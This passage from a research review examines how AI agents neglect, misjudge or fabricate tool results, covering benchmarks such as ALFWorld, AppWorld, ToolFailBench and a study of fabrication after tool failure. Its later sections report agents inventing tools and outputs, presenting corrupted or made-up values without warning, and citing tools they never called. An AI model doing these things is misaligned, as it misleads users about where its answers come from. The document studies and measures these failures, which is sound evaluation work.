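| DeepSeek V3.2, prompting only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

For DeepSeek V3.2, the gain on ALFWorld is about three tasks out of 134. The gains in the small trained models are much larger, but those models also learned to write the extra text during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling one belief differently. Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When DeepSeek V3.2 instead reflected several times before acting, it used more tokens and reached only 46.3% on ALFWorld.

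It is less clear whether the estimate works as a prediction. Wang and colleagues argue that stating an expectation allows the agent to be surprised when the result differs. But in both their formula and their prompt, the model can already read the new result when it writes the estimate, so it may make up an expectation to fit. Repeated probing during the procedure showed the largest improvement after the last step, in which the agent writes the updated description. By then the agent has often written the correct fact just before the probe question, which makes the question easy to answer correctly.

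### Commitment to a written thought

Once an agent has written a thought, its next action depends heavily on that thought. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, measured this with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a) \log p(a).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one action and $\log n$ when it gives $n$ actions equal probability. Over 134 ALFWorld tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had a mean entropy of 1.23 when it chose actions without writing a thought and 0.30 when it wrote one first. If the logarithms are natural, these values are equivalent to choosing among 3.4 and 1.35 equally likely actions, respectively.

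A narrower choice of actions can help. A thought often names the next action, and the same model completed 29.1% of the tasks with thoughts and 21.6% without. Narrowing becomes a problem when the thought is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested different thoughts in an agent that had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while mistaken or conflicting thoughts made unsuitable ones more likely.

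That test covers a single moment in a single task, but its result agrees with the larger experiment in *Computation, Not Memory*, where Qwen3-8B often followed swapped reasoning that contradicted the observation. Together, these interventions show that a wrong thought can override evidence in the context. The entropy figures alone couldn't show this, because they don't measure whether the model chose well.

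Thoughts also led to failures on tasks that the same model completed without them, even with the stronger GPT-4o. In one run, the agent had to put a clean soap bar on a countertop. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then planned to search that cabinet for the soap bar, although it had already seen that the cabinet didn't contain one. It got stuck in a loop, which it may have prolonged by imitating its own earlier responses. When the researchers replaced the plan with a sentence about the agent's current situation and goal, the agent went elsewhere and succeeded.

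ReflAct instructs the agent to reflect on its state in relation to the task goal before every action, rather than only plan the next step. For example, after finding a spray bottle, the agent writes that it is at the second cabinet and is now closer to its goal of putting the bottle on the toilet.

| Model | ALFWorld, no thought | ALFWorld, ordinary thoughts (ReAct) | ALFWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
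| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |

Thoughts that only stated the current situation or the goal did worse than ordinary thoughts, so repeating facts isn't enough. However, Kim and colleagues also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to contain such reflections, so some of the gain may come from the example. ReflAct improves what the thought contains, but the action still depends on the thought as much as before. The gains therefore support the claim that poor thoughts cause failures, but they don't show that agents would do better if they relied on their thoughts less.

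### A judgment that does not reach the action

An agent can also assess its evidence correctly, and state that assessment, without changing what it does. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this with a search tool they could make fail. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two Wikipedia articles. The agent could take eight actions per question and searched a set of ten paragraphs. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question. Sometimes it failed throughout, sometimes it recovered after one to three results, and sometimes it began to fail only at the third result.

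After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this question or the answer, so they couldn't affect the run. The models called 97 to 100% of a failing tool's results useless. Most models also called relevant paragraphs useful, though Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 57% of them.

The judgments rarely led the agents to stop. The researchers tested the unaided models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 300 fresh questions, having fixed their predictions in advance. After five useless results in a row, these models answered at most 3% of the time and otherwise kept searching. On the original questions, answering at that point would have succeeded 15 to 17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for continuing to search.

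Using a larger model isn't enough to close the gap. Qwen3-32B answered after five such results on 19 of 284 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one, although it answered 114 of the 284 correctly when the program forced it to answer. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped on the evidence without help.

Counting how often agents stop after many useless results can mislead, because a long series of failures also means that much time has passed. An agent that always answers at the sixth step would seem to respond to the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step $t$:

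$$\Delta_t = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

They combined the differences after three to six results into one number, $\Delta$. It is positive if an unbroken series of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop, and zero if the agent decides based on elapsed time or the deadline. A negative value is harder to interpret because it can arise when an agent sensibly answers after finding something useful earlier. In a separate statistical model that accounted for this, each further judgment that a result was useless lowered the unaided 7–8B models' probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02.

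Under the enforced rule, the surrounding program allows the agent only to answer after five useless judgments in a row. The table compares enforcing the rule with stating it in the prompt, and with telling the agent its budget and that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Success is the average over the six patterns of tool failure, one of which has no failures.

| Model | Δ, unaided | Δ, rule stated | Δ, rule enforced | Success, unaided | Success, budget stated | Success, rule enforced |
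|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.31 | +0.33 | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.33 | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.33 | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

The positive $\Delta$ under the enforced rule follows from the rule, but the gain in success does not. That gain shows that the missing step between judgment and action had been reducing success. Stating the budget raised success about as much or more, but the 7–8B models then mostly waited until the deadline to answer. Doubling the number of allowed actions moved these agents' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without making them succeed more often.

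A lack of information doesn't explain the gap well. When the 7–8B models were shown a running count of the results they had judged useless, $\Delta$ stayed between −0.14 and −0.24. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory, it stopped too early. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it stopped before getting any genuine result. Expected benefit doesn't always explain the continued searching either, since Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

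Some of the benefit comes from forcing an answer, regardless of when. When Zhang and colleagues issued useless verdicts equally often but at random steps, the real judgments did only 1.1 to 2.9 points better. The limit of five suits tools that recover after at most three failures, and tools that take longer to recover would need a different limit.

The rule makes answers correct more often, but not necessarily better grounded. In this experiment, agents neglect evidence about the tool's reliability. An agent that acts on this evidence may be right to give up on the tool, but if every search result was irrelevant, it must then answer from memory.

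### Overlooked or never fetched

Agents that seem to ignore evidence have sometimes never looked for it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that change something, such as placing an order or deleting a file, and checks whether the information each action required was already in the context. It counts the information as overlooked if it was there and the action contradicted it, and counts the action as based on an assumption if the information was missing. In one example of such an assumption, an agent that had to delete a payment card from all of a user's applications deleted it from one and never checked the others.

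The sample contained 30 failed runs drawn at random from each of two benchmarks, all by GPT-5-mini in an ordinary ReAct loop. One of the benchmarks, AppWorld, simulates nine everyday applications, including email and shopping.

| Main cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Information overlooked | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Information never fetched | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Other | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

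These samples are small, so the true shares are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 81% for 20 out of 30, and 19% to 51% for 10 out of 30. The labelling methods also differed, which may partly explain the contrast between the benchmarks. A string-matching script sorted the ALFWorld failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 sorted those from AppWorld.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information because it lies many steps back or sits in a long response full of irrelevant fields. Both explanations are plausible and fit earlier research on long inputs, but the counts don't test either. A test would place the same fact at different distances from the action, or in tidy and cluttered responses, and compare the error rates. Wang and colleagues found 95% persistence with only two turns of history, but this doesn't rule out distance as a cause because all their cases involved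 the newest result.

ACCORD adds a second agent that checks each state-changing action before it takes effect. This checker receives the proposed action, the record of the run and the user's task. It can pick out facts from the record and make read-only calls to fetch missing ones. It then approves or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, ACCORD adds the conflicting evidence to the main agent's context, and the main agent proposes again. For example, if a user wants to order the items on an emailed checklist but the shopping cart also holds three others, the checker would inspect the cart before the order is placed. ACCORD also prompts the main agent to explore early and to inspect content before relying on it.

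GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 63.7% to 78.0% on AppWorld's standard tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B from 63.1% to 69.8%. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini solved 85 of 109 tasks, up from 77.

Most of the gain on the harder tasks came from the prompt. GPT-5-mini reached 60.4% with the prompt alone, and the checker added only 2.2 points. On the standard tasks, it reached 72.0% with the prompt alone, and the checker added 6.0 points. Jiang and colleagues didn't test recovering old facts separately from fetching new ones. The share of calls that only read information rose from 70.4% to 82.7% on the standard tasks, which suggests that fetching contributed a good deal. The intervention therefore shows that agents act better with the relevant facts at hand, but it doesn't show how many failures came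 from overlooking evidence they had already seen.

By contrast, GPT-5-mini did worse on ALFWorld when it reconsidered its actions without new evidence. It solved 68 tasks, down from 77, when it used Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own proposal. According to Jiang and colleagues, it often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment. Similarly, DeepSeek V3.2 did no better when it merely reflected more.

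### Unused evidence in scientific work

Agents also often neglect evidence in scientific tasks, at least by the measure used in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on problems in eight areas, including identifying molecules from spectra, finding the ions in a solution and simulating materials. They analyzed the reasoning in a balanced sample of the more than 25,000 runs.

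Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sampled run into a graph. It labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then drew links between them, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. Failure patterns are defined by how steps are linked in this graph. For example, evidence counts as unused if no link leads from it to a later step.

| Pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
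|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief revised during the run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Contradiction left standing | not reported | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In one run, the agent was trying to identify a molecule and retrieved a list of 20 isomers, which are molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. The correct molecule was among them, but the agent guessed without consulting the list.

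The percentages are shares of runs in which a pattern occurs, so 68% is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A run with forty useful results and one unused result seems to count the same as a run in which the agent ignored everything. This makes long runs look worse, and may be one reason why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls and performed best, has the highest share of runs with unused evidence. Some results also don't need a response. Unused evidence was more common in procedural work (82% of runs) than in tasks built around hypotheses (60%), perhaps because procedures return many routine messages. An agent may also revise no belief because it was right from the start.

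The annotation probably misses some uses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the runs in overlapping windows of 20 messages and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a measurement 30 messages later, the measurement and its use would not appear in the same window. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links they reviewed, but this mainly confirms the links the model drew and is weaker evidence about those it left out. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about how often the two commercial models left evidence unused. Its text gives 88% for both, while its table gives the lower values above.

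These patterns are observational, so they can't show why an agent left evidence unused. But Ríos-García and colleagues ran one intervention, starting agents partway through an earlier run. In the spectra and ion tasks, the first steps of a successful run hardly helped, and agents improved only when given nearly all of it. When given nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less.

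The researchers attribute that drop to the influence of the earlier faulty reasoning, which would fit the findings on written thoughts. But the injected steps contained tool calls and results as well as reasoning, and the program reran the calls. The ion task has a limited sample, so a failed run may also have used up material the agent needed. Replacing only the reasoning while keeping the same measurements would distinguish these explanations.

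Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these failures have to be fixed through training and that changes to the program around a model can't fix them. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of program for 1.5%. But they compared only two programs, a ReAct loop and a standard tool-calling loop, and neither makes the agent check its evidence before it acts. ACCORD adds such a check, and it raised the success rate of the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10.8 points on AppWorld's harder tasks. It is not yet known whether this kind of check would also help on tasks involving spectra and ions.

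## Does neglect of tool results explain ungrounded answers?

Neglect of tool results explains some ungrounded answers, but probably only a minority. When 19 models worked on short tasks that each required a tool, they most often failed because they never called it. Ignoring a result they had received was only about a quarter as common. In another test, where tools returned unusable data, some of the bad answers came from trusting the result too much.

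A direct test would measure, in the same agent runs, how much attention the model gave to each tool result and how well the tool results support each claim in its answer. A search found no such study, so the evidence for a link is indirect. The attention studies of search agents didn't check claims. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) measures support instead, by storing every tool output in an "evidence bank" and checking each of the agent's thoughts against it. It counts an unsupported thought as a hallucination even if the model drew it from its own knowledge. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes research on detecting agents' hallucinations as relatively limited.

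### Attention and faulty tool calls

The closest work, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), compares attention with errors in tool calls. It treats the tokens in a model's context as a network, with attention weights as the links. One of its measures, smoothness, is high when strongly linked tokens have similar internal representations. Llama-3.1-8B got 217 of 1,000 tool calls wrong, and a threshold on the smoothness of a single layer detected 213 of them (98.2%).

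Noël calls this near-perfect detection, but only 23.6% of the flagged calls were wrong. The threshold must therefore have flagged about $213 / 0.236 \approx 900$ of the 1,000 calls. Flagging nine calls in ten at random would have caught about 90% of the errors. Combinations of measures did much better, reaching 0.900 for Mistral-7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention patterns therefore contain information about faulty calls. But a model writes a call before it sees the result, so these errors can't come from neglecting that result.

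### The lookback ratio

Most research on attention and unsupported text concerns models that call no tools. A common measure is the lookback ratio, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Lookback Lens* (2024). It compares the average attention per token to the supplied context with the average per token to the text the model has already written. If the context has $|P|$ tokens, the model's own text has $|R|$ tokens, and a head gives weight $w_j$ to token $j$, the ratio is

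$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{w}_P}{\bar{w}_P + \bar{w}_R}, \qquad \bar{w}_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} w_j, \qquad \bar{w}_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} w_j.$$

This can give a very different impression from an attention share, which is a sum. Suppose the context has 900 tokens and the model has written 100. A head gives 0.6 of its weight to the context and 0.4 to the model's own text. The context's attention share is 60%, but its lookback ratio is

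$$\frac{0.6/900}{0.6/900 + 0.4/100} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14.$$

If the head spread its weight evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the share would be 90% and the ratio 0.5. A low ratio is normal for a long context, since most of a web page is irrelevant to any one word of an answer. In the search agents, tool results received about a quarter of the attention, but the rough per-token figures imply a ratio of only about 0.08.

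Lookback Lens computes the ratio separately for every head and trains a simple classifier on all the ratios. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 ratios per token. The classifier can give more weight to the few heads that matter, which a single average can't do.

An agent's context would need finer divisions than the original ratio uses. That ratio treats the whole prompt, including the standing instructions and the question, as one block, which *AggTruth* (2025) considers a weakness when the input changes. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses four segments: the system prompt, the question, the marker that starts the response, and the response so far. It also keeps only the attention heads whose ratios best separate good answers from bad ones. For an agent, each tool result could be its own segment.

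### What attention-based detectors pick up

The classifier works moderately well when researchers train and test it on the same model. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested it on four open-weight models (3 to 12 billion parameters) and seven datasets. It scored between 0.74 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The paper inverts the ratio, putting attention to the model's own text in the numerator. *AggTruth* rates the classifier as the best existing method for checking text in short windows while the model is writing.

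These scores don't show that the models neglected their sources. Researchers use "hallucination" both for text that a source doesn't support and for text that is false. Binkowski and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with reference answers, and some of their datasets supply no document. For all four models, the classifier scored higher on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge (0.81 to 0.87), than on SQuADv2, which tests reading comprehension (0.77 to 0.78). The datasets differ in other ways too, but the classifier evidently works even when the model has no source to neglect.

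Binkowski and colleagues offer another explanation based on attention sinks, which draw weight whatever they mean. In a text of $T$ tokens, they score token $i$ by the average weight it receives from later positions:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} w_{u,i},$$

where $w_{u,i}$ is the weight from token $u$ to token $i$. A classifier that used only the highest of these scores in each head did best in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, though usually by a small margin. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, typically the marker at its very beginning. Weaker sinks were more often in the answer itself.

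Sinks can distort the lookback ratio in either direction. In the example above, suppose that 0.5 of the 0.6 going to the context falls on a single token at the start. The other 899 context tokens then share 0.1, and excluding the sink lowers the ratio from 0.14 to 0.03. A sink in the model's own text lowers the ratio, because it takes weight away from the context. Binkowski and colleagues argue that the lookback ratio detects hallucinations mainly through sinks in the model's own text. They stress that their evidence is correlational, and that testing for causation would require suppressing the sinks and seeing whether hallucinations become rarer.

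The lookback pattern also differs from model to model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth. The tasks were to answer questions, summarize text and describe data, all from supplied source material. The lookback classifier averaged 51.5 on a scale where 50 is chance. When they compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B head by head on the same hallucinated token, the correlation between the two models' lookback ratios was only 0.04. Matching similar heads beforehand raised the average score to 57.1.

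Their own detector, which doesn't depend on the order of the heads, reached 69.4, or 65.6 without access to the model's token probabilities. Some of the attention signal is therefore common to different models, but no single head or fixed value of the ratio indicates neglect in all of them.

The ratio did worst at finding the exact unsupported words in a text. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) compared several methods by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported with the share of unsupported tokens that the method flags. A perfect score is 100.

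| Method | Question answering | Text from data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, single tokens | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of eight tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Attention among the output tokens | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Language model trained to mark the words | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

The zeros exaggerate the weakness of the ratio because unsupported tokens are rare and the classifier had learned to label almost everything as supported. Its rankings might still have contained some information. Ogasa and Arase also took attention from Llama-3-8B, which hadn't written the texts, so they measured how a second model processes an answer rather than how the first one produced it.

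Their own method faced the same obstacle and did far better, even though it ignored attention to the source. It measured how much attention each output token receives from other output tokens and how widely that attention is spread. Unsupported text can therefore be detected from attention patterns that don't measure how much the model attended to its evidence.

### Image-reading models that reason at length

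The closest analogy to an agent that favours its own reasoning is a model that looks at an image, reasons about it in text and then answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) studied mainly R1-Onevision-7B. As it wrote its answer, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image and most of the rest to its reasoning. This figure leaves out the instructions and the system prompt.

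Ma and colleagues also had the model describe images and counted the objects it made up. The correlation between the hallucination rates in its reasoning and in its answers was above 0.96. They conclude that errors start in the reasoning and reach the answer through attention. However, the correlation doesn't involve attention. A cluttered picture could cause mistakes in both places, and an answer that restates the reasoning will repeat its errors however the model divides its attention.

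A second study found the same pattern in more models. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, used 300 images to compare two reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were built on. The reasoning models attended less to the image and hallucinated more. Their answers usually contained hallucinations if the reasoning did, and almost never did otherwise. Some of the drop in attention is expected because the reasoning makes the context longer.

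The pattern of attention across an image may also be more informative than the total amount. In *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), a method that tracked sharp local variations in attention reduced hallucinations more than a version that tracked only the total attention on the image.

An intervention by Ma and colleagues gives better evidence that a weak connection to the image contributes to hallucination. They found about five times as many hallucinations in associative steps, where the model speculates beyond what the image shows, as in other steps. In associative steps, they multiplied the probability of each candidate word by $e^{-\alpha E}$, where $E$ measures the uncertainty about that word in the model's internal representations of the image and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This reduced one measure of hallucination by 30%. Because the intervention changed the choice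 of words and not the attention weights, it supports the broader claim that models neglect the image more than the specific claim about attention.

A model has an image from the start, whereas an agent requests tool results one by one and attends to them most when they arrive. An agent can copy a number or sentence from a tool result into its notes word for word, but a model can only describe an image, and each description may omit details or add false ones. Low attention to the original is therefore riskier for an image than for a short text result that the agent has already copied correctly. A tool can also return an error or a stale record, while these image tests treat the picture as the truth.

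### Inventing tools that don't exist

Some ungrounded answers come from tool calls that never took place. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that only a specific tool could answer, such as the current time in a certain village, with that tool withheld. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it couldn't answer with what was available. Across 296 tools, a model judge counted how often the models invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

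| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |

Yin and colleagues checked several other explanations for the jump to 90.2%. Training the model only on school mathematics, without tools, also raised both rates, which is evidence that the model hadn't simply learned to use tools at every opportunity. The model also largely kept its general ability to follow instructions. Its scores on two tests of that ability fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

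The comparison between training with and without reasoning does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Both versions used the same data, reward and settings, but the one trained with reasoning reached a final reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other. Its greater number of invented tools could come from the reasoning itself or from stronger learning of whatever the reward favoured. Comparing the two versions at equal reward would help separate these explanations. Switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode avoids the problem because it involves no new training, but with no tool available, it added only about four cases of invented tools out of 296.

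Neglect of tool results can't explain these failures, because there were no results to neglect. At most, the models neglected the list of available tools. The experiment shows that more reasoning can make ungrounded answers more common even when reasoning and evidence don't compete.

### Skipping the tool, ignoring the result or adding to it

An answer can be ungrounded even when the right tool is available. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 750 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to distinguish the ways this can happen. Each task requires a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. Another 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require them. The label for each response came from a vote that combined a set of rules with two model judges.

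Depending on the model, the 19 models skipped the tool in 11.80 to 28.53% of the tasks that required it, called it but ignored the result in 0.67 to 30.43%, and added invented data in 0.13 to 2.42%. The table shows results for seven of the models and the average of all 19.

| Model | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Data invented | Result used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 86.33% |
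| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 79.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 79.28% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 79.14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% | 75.84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 62.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 47.32% |
| Average of all 19 | 19.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 75.0% |

On average, skipping the tool accounts for about 77% of the failures, ignoring the result for 19% and inventing data for 4%. The two Llama models raise the average for ignored results, which falls to about 13% without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, ignored results make up more than half of the failures. That model also called a tool in 98% of the tasks that didn't need one, so frequent tool calls don't show that a model uses the results.

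The share of ignored results also varies by subject. By the rules alone, the median across the 17 other models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with the returned ones. However, the rules are strict because they count a result as ignored whenever the expected value is missing from the answer. The two judges together overruled the rules in 8.4% of all cases, often because a model had expressed the right value differently.

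These rates measure what the models wrote, not why they wrote it. A model that gave a remembered share price might have overlooked the tool's figure or judged it implausible. The tasks also make neglect unlikely, since each involves one short exchange and the result arrives just before the answer. In a run of fifty turns, the relevant result may be far back in the context, and the share of ignored results could be much higher.

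Two models that Soni left out of the main comparison made no valid tool calls in the tasks that required them. For one of them, a fault in the program that reads its tool calls may have contributed. Some of the two models' answers still cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value. A reader who saw only such an answer would think the model had looked the value up, and checking the answer's tone or format wouldn't reveal the problem.

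### When the tool fails

A model may also have called the right tool and received nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as a question asking for a bank account's balance. They forced the model to call the tool, which always returned one of eight types of failure. Their main analysis mostly uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was described as providing.

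A response counts as dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or gives a false reason for not answering. False reasons were rare. The second column of figures shows results with an added instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest, plain prompt | Dishonest, told to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| *Failure signalled* | | |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
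| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| *Status "ok", no usable value* | | |
| Value blacked out | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Response cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| *All eight types* | 10.2% | 14.1% |

When a tool explicitly reported a failure, the model almost always passed that on. It did worst when the tool returned the status "ok" with unusable content in place of an answer.

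Neglect doesn't fit this pattern well. The definition of fabrication covers both invented values, such as a balance of $4,182.30, and unusable values that the model passes on, such as "#Zx!!". A model that passes on a corrupted value has judged it badly, but it has clearly used the result. An outdated value that it repeats is even grounded in this report's sense. Sethi and colleagues don't say how many fabrications were copied and how many were invented. But the rates were highest when there was a blacked-out or corrupted value to copy, so copying may account for a large part of the fabrications.

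The effect of telling the model to rely on the tool also suggests that neglect doesn't explain the fabrication. If the model had fabricated values because it neglected the tool's result, this instruction should have helped. Instead, fabrication rose from 8.4% to 14.0%, and it rose by 6 to 17 points in three other models. The rate was 12.1% with a stronger version of the instruction, so the effect doesn't simply grow with emphasis.

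Giving the model an explicit way to report failure helped most. Sethi and colleagues told it to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and explained what counted as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Asking the model to verify the result, without requiring such a line, reduced them only to 6.5%. The model could evidently recognise most of these failures when it had to classify them, much like the search agents that judged results useless and kept searching anyway. However, the required line may also have made the model read the result more carefully.

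Every question in the benchmark involved a failed tool, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how often the new line would make a model reject a good result. The judge also came from the same family as the model it graded, and the researchers checked its labels against a human's on only 30 responses.

### Which ungrounded answers neglect could explain

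Neglect is a possible explanation only if the context contained a usable result when the model answered.

| What happened | Could neglect of a tool result explain it? |
|---|---|
| The model had a good result and gave a different value | Yes, but it may also have read the result and rejected it |
| The model used the result and added unsupported details | In part, if it lost track of what the result covered |
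| The model invented a value after the tool failed | Only if it overlooked the signs of failure |
| The model passed on an unusable value | No, it relied on the result too much |
| The model answered without calling the tool | No, there was no result |
| The model invented a tool and its output | No, there was no result |

Even if neglect caused every ignored result and every invented detail in Soni's tasks, it would account for only about 23% of the failures on average. This figure can't be generalized to all agents, because it varies so much between models and long runs give a model more opportunities to lose track of a result. But it does mean that anyone investigating an agent's ungrounded answers should first check whether the agent fetched the evidence at all, which requires only the transcript.

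Attention measurements could help explain the remaining cases if researchers combined them with an intervention. They could take runs in which a usable result was present, label each claim in the answer as supported or unsupported, and compare how much attention the relevant passage received in the two groups. They could then raise the attention to that passage, as in the experiment with tool descriptions, to test whether unsupported claims become supported. If they didn't, the model had probably processed the passage but not followed it.

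## How is an answer checked against what the tools returned?

The usual method is to split the answer into single claims and check each one against the run's tool results. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported. It depends heavily on what counts as support, and even a perfect score doesn't show that the answer is true or that the agent got it from its tools.

### Counting supported claims

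Checking an answer claim by claim goes back to two papers. FActScore (2023) split long texts into single claims, and RAGAS (2023, formally published in 2024) used a language model to estimate the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports.

Suppose a user asks how headcount has changed at the company in the earlier example. The agent calls the staff directory twice, and it returns 4,120 for this year and 4,000 for last year. The agent's answer contains five claims.

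| Claim in the answer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The company employs 4,120 people. | Copied from the first tool result |
| A year ago it employed 4,000. | Copied from the second tool result |
| Its headcount has grown by 3%. | Correctly calculated from the two results |
| It was founded in 1987. | True, but remembered from training |
| Most of the new staff work in sales. | Invented |

The score is 2/5 if only copied facts count as supported, and 3/5 if a correct calculation also counts. It would be 4/5 in an ordinary fact-check, because the founding year is true.

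It makes more sense to count the calculation as support, since the growth rate follows from the two tool results. Otherwise the score would depend on whether the agent used a calculator tool, which would have put 3% in a tool result and made it count as copied. But a checker that accepts calculations has to redo them, and someone has to decide how long a chain of inference can be and still count as support.

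The score also depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. If it treats the two headcounts as one claim ("4,120 people, up from 4,000"), the score falls from 3/5 to 2/4, although the answer hasn't changed. An agent can raise its score by saying less. For example, an answer that gives only the two headcounts scores 2/2.

Model judges also make mistakes. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) ran RAGAS with GPT-5.4 as the judge on 200 claims from FEVER, a benchmark of short factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The judge classified 88% of the claims correctly but caught only 63% of those that the evidence refuted. This task was easier than checking an agent's answer, because each claim was a single sentence and the judge had only a few passages to read. After a long agent run, the judge may have to find one relevant sentence among dozens of tool results.

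### Weighting claims by type of evidence

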